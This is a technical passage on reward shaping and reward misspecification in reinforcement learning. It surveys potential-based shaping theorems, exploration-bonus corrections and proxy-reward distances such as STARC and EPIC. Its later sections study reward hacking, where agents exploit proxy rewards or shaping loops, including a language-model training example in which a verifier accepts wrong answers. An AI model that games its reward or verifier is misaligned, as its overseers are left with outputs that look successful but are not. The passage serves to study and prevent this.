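Their proof uses discounted visit counts. The count d(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. The expected return is then

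J = Σ d(s, a) × (average reward for a in s),

summed over all states and actions. The policy and the dynamics determine the counts, and the reward supplies the weights. Expected return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts.

For example, in a task with one state, an agent might choose at every step among actions X, Y and Z, which earn 3, 2 and 0. With γ = 0.9, each policy's three counts add up to 10. Always choosing X gives the counts (10, 0, 0), and choosing X half the time and Z half the time gives (5, 0, 5), for a return of 15. The counts of all policies form a triangle whose corners are the three policies that always choose the same action. Because the return is linear in the counts, policies with equal returns lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle. One of these lines joins the Y corner to the policy that chooses X two-thirds of the time and Z one-third of the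 time, both of which return 20.

Another reward ranks all the policies the same way only if it has the same lines and increases in the same direction. The rewards for X, Y and Z must then be 3a + b, 2a + b and b, for some positive a and any b. The factor a is a scaling, and the constant b is a potential-based term. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 put the three actions in the right order but don't have this form. With these rewards, always choosing Y returns 10, which is less than the 15 from mixing X and Z equally. With the true rewards, always choosing Y returns 20, which is more than the mixture returns. Preserving the policy ordering therefore requires ranking every randomised policy correctly too. This requirement is strict, but agents usually do randomise while they explore.

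With more states, the triangle becomes a solid region in a space of higher dimension. Skalse and Abate showed that this dimension is the number of states multiplied by one less than the number of actions. If two linear functions rank all the points of a solid region alike, one is the other times a positive factor, plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the factor, and a potential on the starting states accounts for the constant. That leaves pairs of rewards for which each policy has the same return under both. Skalse and Abate showed by counting dimensions that all such pairs differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.

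One can also state both theorems in terms of the advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards have the same advantages exactly when they differ by shaping and S′-redistribution. Scaling multiplies all advantages by the same factor, so two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when their advantages are proportional. They share their optimal policies exactly when their advantages are zero for the same state-action pairs.

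Using a policy's value function as the potential turns the shaped reward into that policy's advantage. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for any policy. For example, with V* as the potential on the six-square floor, the shaped reward for each move was its advantage.

### What knowing the dynamics adds

Suppose a designer knows the dynamics but not the task's rewards, and wants to add a term that is safe whatever those rewards are. As the opening section showed, all policies must earn the same amount from such a term. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward with this property trivial, and note that applying shaping and S′-redistribution to a constant reward produces every trivial reward. So the only terms the designer can add besides potentials are those that average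 to zero over the next states of each action, such as subtracting 5 at the door and adding 20 in the ditch. To add any other term safely, the designer has to know something about how good the actions are.

For a designer who doesn't know the dynamics, shaping and scaling are nearly the only reward changes guaranteed to leave the best behaviour the same. In their longer 2024 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate considered every probability distribution over runs from a given state, including distributions that no policy could produce. Two rewards rank all of these distributions in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping and scaling.

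Policies under ordinary dynamics cannot produce every distribution, so exceptions are possible. In Skalse and Abate's counterexample, only one action in one state ever earns a reward. Under the first reward, that action earns 1 if the agent stays in the state and 0.5 if it moves to another state. The other reward swaps these numbers. Shaping and scaling cannot turn one reward into the other. But under both, a policy's return is the discounted number of times it takes that action, multiplied by a positive number, so the two rewards rank policies the same way whatever the dynamics. Skalse and Abate did not identify all such exceptions.

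### Same optimum, different second choice

The two theorems differ in practice when training stops short of the best policy. Suppose the designer of the three-action task changes the rewards for X, Y and Z from 3, 2 and 0 to 3, 0 and 2. X is still the only best action, so the change is optimality-preserving, and an agent that learns to choose X loses nothing. But an agent that has tried only Y and Z now settles on Z, and earns a true reward of 0 per step instead of the 2 it would have earned without the change. The advantages change from 0, −1 and −3 to 0, −3 and −1, so the new ones are not proportional to the old.

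Skalse and Abate proved that pairs of rewards like this exist in every environment except those with just one state and two actions, where knowing which action is better determines the whole ranking. The three-action task has seven possible sets of best actions but infinitely many ways of ranking the policies, so knowing the best actions usually reveals little about how the other policies compare. Exceptions include the case where two of the three actions tie for best.

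### Agents that randomise on purpose

Some agents sometimes choose actions other than the best one. A softmax policy, also called Boltzmann-rational, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), so a larger β makes the agent favour the best action more strongly. An entropy-regularised agent instead maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of its choices multiplied by 1/β.

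These two policies are identical in a task with one state but can differ in tasks with more, because the entropy-regularised agent also values the chance to randomise later. Suppose the agent can go left, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or right, which earns nothing and leads to a room with four doors. Each door earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1 and going right 0.9. At β = 1, the softmax policy goes left about 52 per cent of the time. The entropy-regularised agent goes right about 76 per cent of the time, because it gets a bonus for choosing among the doors at random. Skalse and Abate point out that such an agent may favour a suboptimal action, whereas a softmax policy always gives the best actions the highest probability.

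Despite this difference, the same reward changes preserve both policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that these changes are exactly potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two. Shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, even when the Q-function includes the entropy bonus, so the action probabilities stay the same. A designer can thus shape the reward of an entropy-regularised agent without changing its target policy, even where that policy is not optimal for the task.

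Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant other than 1 changes how often a softmax policy chooses each option. With β = 1 and rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the policy chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities of 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 per cent. Doubling the rewards changes these to 87.9, 11.9 and 0.2 per cent, the same as doubling β. Halving the rewards would make the agent's choices more random.

This sensitivity to scale is hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate proved that if a rule for turning rewards into policies is continuous and ignores scaling, it must produce the same policy for every reward. As any reward is scaled down towards zero, continuity means its policy must approach the policy for a reward of zero everywhere. Since scaling doesn't change the policy, the two policies must be the same.

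Changes that preserve only the optimum can also lower the true reward these agents earn, even if they have learned every action's value perfectly. If the rewards for X, Y and Z change from 3, 2 and 0 to 3, 0 and 2, the softmax policy at β = 1 still chooses X 70.5 per cent of the time, but it now chooses Z more often than Y. Its average true reward falls from 2.64 to 2.19 per step.

The table sets out what each change preserves and what the designer has to know to make it safely.

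| Change to the reward | Optimal actions in every state | Policy ordering | Softmax and entropy-regularised policies | Knowledge of the dynamics needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same | Same | Change, as if β had changed | None |
| Potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Same | None, but the designer must use the agent's γ |
| S′-redistribution | Same | Same | Same | The probability of each next state |
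| Masking unreachable transitions | Same in reachable states only | Same for returns from the usual start | Same in reachable states only | Which transitions are reachable |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | Same | Can change | Change | The transition probabilities and enough about action values to keep the same actions best |

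## Episode endings, changing potentials and exploration bonuses

Potential-based shaping works because the potential an agent gains on entering a state cancels against the potential it loses on leaving. This cancellation fails if the episode ends before the agent leaves, or if the designer changes the potential in between. A potential that depends on the agent's action causes a different problem. Researchers have found fixes for all of these cases, and have since used similar ideas to convert rewards that were not originally potential-based, such as exploration bonuses.

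### Where an episode ends

Suppose a robot stands in front of two exits, both of which end the episode. One gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and there is no discounting. The designer assigns a potential of 0 to the robot's current position, 0 to the good exit and 2 to the worthless one. The good exit now gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the worthless one gives 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, so the robot prefers the wrong exit. The robot keeps the extra 2 because the episode ends there, whereas in a longer episode it would lose the 2 on its next step.

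When a run stops in state s_N after N steps, the discounted shaping rewards telescope to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the first term depends on where and when the run stops, and the agent can influence both. In Grześ's example, one exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The shaping reverses the agent's preference between them for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

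Setting the potential to zero in whichever state the run stops fixes this. Grześ had earlier proposed omitting the shaping reward on the final step instead, but that only moves the problem back one step. If the squares just before the two exits have potentials of 0 and 2, the robot gains 2 on entering the second square and never loses it. With a terminal potential of zero, the final step from that square subtracts the 2.

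The same rule applies when a time limit cuts off a run. The state where the run stops counts as terminal only in that run and keeps its usual potential in others. This can still mislead an agent that can't observe how much time is left, as it did in Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments.

Without discounting, the terminal potentials can be nonzero if they are all equal, because every run gains the same amount. With discounting, a shared terminal potential C adds γᴺC to the return of an N-step run, so a positive C rewards the agent for finishing sooner and a negative C rewards it for delaying.

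Terminal potentials also matter when several agents learn together. The usual solution concept there is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. Grześ shows that this fails if an ending has a non-zero potential. In his example, the first agent can choose a safe route that earns 9, or a branch where the pair earns 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Failing to match is not an equilibrium in the original game, because the first agent would do better by taking the safe route, but it becomes one if the −10 ending is given a large enough potential.

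A potential that fails to cancel can also be useful. The R-max algorithm builds a model of the task and plans as if every unexplored state were an endpoint of very high value, which leads the agent to explore those states. If they all have zero potential, shaping doesn't affect where the agent explores. Grześ proved that they can have any non-negative potential without undermining this optimism, so a designer can direct the agent to the more promising ones first. Once the agent knows a state well, its potential cancels as usual.

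### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want the potential to improve during training, for instance by basing it on the agent's latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that this is safe if the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the version of the potential in use when the agent is in s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the version in use when it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves s′, it loses Φₖ₊₁(s′), which is exactly what it gained on arriving. Everything cancels except −Φ₀(s₀), as with a fixed potential.

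The cancellation fails if the designer uses the same version of the potential for both ends of a step and updates it between steps. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent gains 4 for entering a room. If the designer then lowers the room's potential to 1, the agent loses only 1 for leaving, for a net gain of 3. A potential that measures how unfamiliar a place is will fall after almost every visit, so the agent can repeatedly gain reward by visiting places whose potential is about to drop.

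Bahrpeyma's other assumptions are much the same as those for a fixed potential, including a discount factor below 1 and a terminal potential that the agent's last action can't affect. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting Q-values does not hold for changing potentials.

What the guarantee means depends on what makes the potential change. If the designer fixes the potential's schedule in advance, one can treat time as part of the state, and the theorem compares policies in the original task with a clock added. Visit counts can work the same way if the state includes them.

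If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the reward for a given step depends on what the agent has learned so far. The shaped task is then a Markov decision process only if the state also includes the learner's internal parameters. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged process does not imply one for the original task. The shaping rewards still cancel when summed along any single run, but there is no longer one fixed shaped task whose best policies can be compared with the original ones. The theorem also does not establish that a learner will converge when its rewards change with its own estimates.

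### Re-scoring stored experience

Many algorithms, including DQN, store the agent's past steps in a replay buffer and train on each many times. If the potential has changed since the agent took a step, the program may recalculate that step's shaping reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of doing this, only one of which is safe.

The example of the robot on six squares shows the difference. Suppose each square's potential was at first minus the number of moves to the goal, and the designer later added 3 to the potential of every square except the goal. The table gives the discounted returns, including the prize of 10, for three ways of scoring the steps.

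| Scoring of each step | Quick route | Bump into the wall forever |
|---|---|---|
| Old potential at both ends | 11.10 | 3.00 |
| New potential at both ends | 8.10 | 0 |
| New potential on arrival, old one on departure | 16.23 | 30.00 |

Using either version consistently leaves the quick route better by 8.1, as it was without shaping. Mixing the two adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to every step that doesn't reach the goal. The robot can keep collecting this amount until it finishes, so bumping forever is now worth almost twice as much as delivering the parcel.

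Re-scoring both ends of a transition with the current potential is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, so the best policies are those of the original task. However, the agent is trying to learn the Q-values Q* − Φ, which shift every time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of different shaping problems. These problems all have the same best policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network can keep up with the changes.

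### Advice about actions

A potential over states can express "it is good to be here" but not "turn left here". In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended potentials to pairs of states and actions. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum again collapses, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing. Suppose turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 4, and an adviser who favours turning left gives it a potential of 3 and turning right a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are 5 − 3 = 2 for left and 4 for right, so an agent that simply picks the larger one turns right. To correct this, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, by picking the one with the largest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

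Advice can be hard to express as a potential. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues give the example of an adviser who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one of these states to the other and the agent then repeats it, the shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0 without discounting, so the advice has no effect. They wanted to let the adviser specify any reward R† directly and have a program convert it into a potential.

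Their program learns a second value function Φ alongside the Q-values, using the negative of the adviser's reward. Once learned, this function satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

and rearranging gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward is therefore equal to the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also calculated that the shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by Φ₀, the first version of the potential. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, it would follow that the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions.

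In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, the advice was to move right or down towards the goal in the far corner. Agents given the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time because they found a loop that kept earning the bonus. Agents given the converted advice learned the task faster than agents without advice.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the calculation contains a mistake. When an agent chooses an action at time t, the sum of the future shaping rewards leaves −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the current potential, and not −Φ₀(s, a). Starting Φ at zero therefore removes this term only for the first action. Once Φ has settled, the agent receives the task reward plus, on average, the adviser's reward. It would receive the same from a plain bonus, which can change the best policy.

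The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, so they did not reveal the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid in which the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the best route, and more exploration didn't help. Agents that added the current Φ back at each choice found the best route.

This correction made the method safe but no longer useful, because even with good advice, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that Φ becomes more and more negative as positive advice accumulates. The correction uses the latest value of Φ, while the Q-values still reflect its smaller magnitudes from earlier in training, so the recommended actions look worse than they are.

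The replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only and learns a separate function Φ from the negated advice. It then chooses the action with the largest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). Because Φ is learned from the negated advice, subtracting it favours the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero, after which the advice no longer influences the agent's choices.

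Agents using PIES found the best route on the small grid even with bad advice, and good advice helped them learn faster on the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues faded the advice out at a speed that depended on its quality. On the small grid, they faded bad advice out over about 5 episodes and good advice over about 50. A designer who can't tell whether the advice is good has to guess how fast to fade it. The guarantee also requires enough training after the advice is gone for the agent to correct any mistakes the advice caused.

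### Exploration bonuses that the agent has to return

An agent that rarely finds a reward by chance may need bonus rewards to explore. Bonuses that a program generates for this purpose, often for reaching unfamiliar states, are called intrinsic motivation. One well-known version, random network distillation (RND), trains a neural network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The agent receives a bonus where the prediction is poor, which tends to happen in states it has seldom visited.

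Exploration bonuses can distract the agent from its task. A standard example is an agent in a maze that stops in front of a television showing random images, where it keeps earning the bonus because it can never learn to predict the next image. The classic theorem doesn't apply to these bonuses, because they usually depend on the agent's whole history and they are not differences of a potential over states.

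Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to make most exploration bonuses safe. In their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts all of them, scaled up to offset the discounting. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent collects bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 1 on the first three steps of a four-step episode. These are worth 1 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 2.26 at the start. On the fourth step, the program subtracts 1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 1/0.9, or about 3.10, which is also worth 2.26 at the start, so the discounted total is zero.

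To see why this is potential-based, let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which is the shaping reward for a potential of −Uₜ. The program doesn't need to compute this potential in advance, because it only has to give the bonus. With a terminal potential of zero, though, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards from step t onwards would be Uₜ, which depends on what the agent does. Forbes and colleagues therefore choose a terminal potential of −U₀/γᴺ, which produces the subtraction on the last step. The sum then equals minus the bonuses the agent has already received, each scaled up to account for the delay, and the agent's present action can't change that amount.

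The proof assumes that episodes end and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Most exploration bonuses, including RND, meet the second condition. An exception is empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions can have a large effect.

The method can still mislead an agent while it learns. If bonuses are always positive, the agent receives many small rewards and then a large penalty at the end, and may learn to avoid whatever it saw near the end of an episode, which is often the goal. Forbes and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the average bonus at every step before the last, so that both the ordinary bonuses and the final correction average zero.

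Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, also let the program take bonuses back at other times, using generalized reward matching (GRM). The designer specifies what share of each bonus the program subtracts at each step. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program can't subtract a bonus before the agent receives it. If the program subtracts each bonus immediately, the agent receives no net bonus, and if it waits until the last step, the result is PBIM. It can also wait a fixed number of steps. With a delay of one step and γ = 0.9, the program subtracts 1/0.9, or about 1.11, on the step after a bonus of 1.

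Forbes and colleagues proved that every reward built this way is potential-based and preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies can be written this way. They still assume that bonuses do not depend on later actions.

They tested these methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent sees only part of the grid and receives a reward of 1 at the goal. It also received a bonus of α/n for the n-th visit to a position, which gives it a reason to dawdle. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent one step from the goal loses 0.005 by waiting for a step. If it has visited its current square three times, a fourth visit earns 0.025/4, or about 0.006, so waiting is worthwhile. The results for these settings were:

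| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps needed, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | Never learned |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| Taken back at the end | 634.7 | Never learned |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 |
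| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 37.5 | 1.67 |

The plain bonus was necessary for learning but made the agents slow to finish, as the calculation suggests. A delay of 10 steps removed most of the dawdling and also sped up training. All the versions that take the bonus back have the same optimal policies in theory, yet one never learned the task and another settled on routes about 40 per cent longer than the best in the table. With a smaller bonus and a lower discount factor, where dawdling seldom increases the return, all the methods ended up within about two steps of each other.

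In a second test, agents had to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away, a task easy enough to learn without a bonus. Agents without one found the best route in about 500 episodes, while agents with a plain RND bonus took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. Taking the bonus back and subtracting its average removed most of this delay.

### Changing a bonus only where it does harm

These methods did much worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores by chance and exploration bonuses are close to essential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a plain RND bonus. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99. To take back a bonus from the start of the longest episodes, PBIM has to divide it by 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, which makes it more than 10¹⁹ times larger. Penalties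 of this size made the agents stand still almost immediately, and they never scored a point.

GRM worked best with a delay of one step but still scored less than the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. Fading out a bonus preserves the optimal policy, but the agents still needed the bonus to find rewards.

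Forbes and colleagues argue that the potential-based methods are also more restrictive than necessary, because they make the total bonus independent of the agent's actions. If a designer adds a bonus equal to the task reward, every return doubles, which is harmless, but GRM would turn the bonus into a reward that no longer favours good actions. The theorem about Ψ in the previous section shows that the rewards for inferior actions can change freely as long as those actions remain inferior.

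Their method, ADOPS, uses this freedom. It relies on estimates of two kinds of value, one for the task reward and one for the bonuses, which some exploration algorithms already learn separately. For each action, the program checks whether the bonus reverses the comparison between that action and the agent's current policy:

- If the action is worse than the current policy on the task reward alone, the program lowers the bonus just enough to keep it worse overall.
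- If the action is at least as good on the task reward alone, the program raises the bonus just enough to keep it at least as good overall.
- If the bonus doesn't reverse the comparison, the program leaves it alone.

For example, suppose the current policy is worth 10 in task reward and 3 in bonuses, for a total of 13. Another action is worth 8 in task reward but earns a bonus of 4 now and bonuses worth 2 later, for a total of 14. The program reduces the immediate bonus from 4 to just under 3, which brings the total to just under 13. If the immediate bonus had been 2, the total would have been 12, and the program would not have changed the bonus.

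ADOPS does not require episodes to end, and bonuses may depend on future actions. But its proof assumes accurate value estimates, although Forbes and colleagues argue that it extends to estimates with bounded errors. The checks alone also don't determine which of several improvements the agent will choose, since a bonus can still favour a lesser one. The proof therefore also assumes that the learning algorithm doesn't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy that it strictly prefers under any mixture of the two. This guarantee is weaker than that of the 1999 theorem, which holds for any learner and needs no estimates.

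In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPS scored higher than PBIM, GRM and PIES. A variant that starts with the plain bonus and phases in the corrections as the value estimates improve scored highest, and was the only version that Forbes and colleagues report as significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). The agents had limited training, so these scores show that the corrections don't prevent learning, but not that the agents were approaching an optimal policy.

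### Treating exploration as part of the task

The methods above treat exploration as a distraction from a task whose best policy is fixed. In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Lidayan and colleagues instead make exploration part of the task. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent doesn't know which of several possible tasks it faces. The state consists of the agent's situation and everything it has experienced so far. An experience can therefore be valuable because it puts the agent in a good position or because it provides useful information.

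A potential φ can then depend on the whole history h, with the shaping reward

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

To convert a bonus, the designer uses the quantity the bonus measures as the potential. For example, a novelty bonus could become a potential equal to the number of different states the agent has visited.

On the six-square floor, a plain bonus of 2 for each new square would make the robot take the zigzag, worth 14.75, instead of a quick route, worth 13.52. A potential equal to twice the number of squares visited so far, and zero once the episode ends, avoids this. The first move to a new square then earns 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, while a push against the wall at the start earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The robot still has an immediate incentive to explore, but the discounted shaping rewards add up to −2 on every route, so the quick routes remain the best.

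The history determines the potential at every step, so the telescoping argument applies without the difficulties that arise when a potential depends on a learner outside the model. The shaping preserves the best strategy for learning and acting under uncertainty, given the agent's initial beliefs about the possible tasks. That strategy explores only as long as the information is likely to be worth the reward given up to get it, so it may stop exploring before the agent has found the best policy for its actual task.

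## How much error in a reward is safe

The exact guarantees assume that the designer starts from the right reward. Often the designer has only a proxy, which resembles the intended reward but leaves something out or gets some values wrong. A proxy is harmless if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, but by the theorem on policy orderings, the two can then differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and scaling. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker kinds of resemblance that still limit the damage.

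### Proxies that never reverse a comparison

In their 2022 paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. An unhackable proxy may give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ, or different returns to policies whose true returns are equal, but it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. If its only changes to that ranking are new ties, the proxy is a simplification of the true reward. Trivial rewards, which give every policy the same return, are unhackable with every reward but give an agent nothing to learn from, so only non-trivial proxies are of interest.

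In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1, but the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy values are 1, 1 and 0. The true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair as long as the robot doesn't randomise. To raise the proxy return, the robot has to clean more of the first two rooms, and the most it can give up is the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room it gains. If the designer forgets the bedroom too, the proxy values are 1, 0 and 0. The proxy then favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, although those two are worth twice as much.

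Rounding can also be safe or unsafe. Giving all three rooms a proxy value of 1 is a simplification of true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one under both sets of values. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy ranks it below them.

Randomising makes even the first proxy hackable. Suppose the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time. Its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5 and its true return falls from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent can use any randomised policy, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward only if the two rank all policies in the same order.

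The three-action task from earlier, where X, Y and Z earn 3, 2 and 0, shows why. A proxy that pays 1 for X and nothing for Y or Z has lines of equal return that run across the triangle of visit counts in a different direction from those of the true reward. The two lines through any policy inside the triangle cross and divide the area around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher than at that policy and the true return is lower. Every point near the policy is also a policy, so the agent can move into that wedge. The wedge disappears only if the two lines coincide and both returns rise in the same direction. Because all the lines for a reward are parallel, the two rewards then rank all policies in the triangle the same way.

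With more states, the lines become flat surfaces in a higher-dimensional space, and the same argument applies. It needs only a small solid patch of policies, so considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. For example, an agent that chooses X 95 per cent of the time and Y otherwise has a proxy return of 9.5 and a true return of 29.5. If it switches to choosing X 96 per cent of the time and Z otherwise, its proxy return rises to 9.6 but its true return falls to 28.8.

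Exceptions can arise if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, because the list may contain no two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Over the three policies that always take the same action, the proxy that rewards only X is a simplification of the true reward, since it ties Y with Z and reverses no comparison. Skalse and colleagues proved that finite lists allow such proxies. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Just before the first comparison reverses, it becomes a tie, and the reward at that point is unhackable but no longer equivalent to the original.

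The original statement of this result is slightly too broad. If the list has only two policies, the first tie makes the reward trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Its main results are about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. For these agents, a similar impossibility holds without the exception for finite lists.

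Unhackability can be useful even over a list of two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable over a list consisting of the proxy's own optimal policy and a reference policy. If the optimal policy has the higher proxy return, its true return is therefore no lower than the reference policy's.

### Why hackable does not mean hacked

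By this definition, almost every reward that people write is hackable. Skalse and colleagues apply the result to narrow tasks and find that a reward for a single chore is hackable as a proxy for everything people care about. They conclude that designers should limit the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

They also concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It treats the loss of 0.7 out of 30 in the example above the same as a total loss. It is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an agent is unlikely to discover. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. But if such behaviour is simple, the agent may find it early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and the agent may then abandon the behaviour as optimisation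 continues.

Whether an agent will hack a hackable reward is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition to a single training run, in which a program checks a language model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Suppose that during training the share of answers that are correct and accepted rises from 40 to 50 per cent, while the share that are wrong but accepted rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Wrong answers now make up 23 per cent of those accepted, up from 11 per cent, but the model is also correct more often. This is not reward hacking under the 2022 paper's definition, because that would require correctness to fall while acceptance rises.

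### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A designer who can tolerate small losses needs a measure of how wrong a proxy reward is. Comparing the proxy with the intended reward number by number doesn't work. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward by a large constant changes its numbers greatly without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

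STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that avoids this problem. Skalse and colleagues compute them in three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to take the value function V of any fixed policy and replace the reward for action a in state s with the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).
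2. Normalise. Divide the result by its overall size, such as the square root of the sum of its squares, so that scaling makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the three-action task, if the fixed policy chooses uniformly at random, the first step subtracts the average of the three rewards. The true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Dividing these by their Euclidean norm, 2.16, gives 0.62, 0.15 and −0.77. The table shows how far several proxies are from this reward, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. The last column shows the most true return that can be lost by switching from any policy to one with an equal or higher proxy return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns.

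| Proxy rewards for X, Y and Z | STARC distance | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.19 | 33% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3, 0, 2 | 0.65 | 89% |
| −3, −2, 0 | 1 | 100% |

As the opening section noted, this loss is at most a constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues also proved that some switch always loses at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The constants can depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 can mean different losses in different tasks.

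Gleave and colleagues proposed an earlier distance, EPIC, in 2020. It removes the effect of shaping by averaging over states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). EPIC doesn't require the dynamics, so it can't account for S′-redistribution and may assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies alike. Its bound on regret is also weaker, because it scales with the size of the numbers in the reward, which shaping can make very large. The bound can then be at least as large as the difference between the best and worst policies, so it permits even the worst policy.

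Skalse and colleagues tested 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated tasks and found that the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. They also tested STARC on a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, probably because sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The estimates still put the altered rewards in the expected order.

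### Stopping before the proxy misleads

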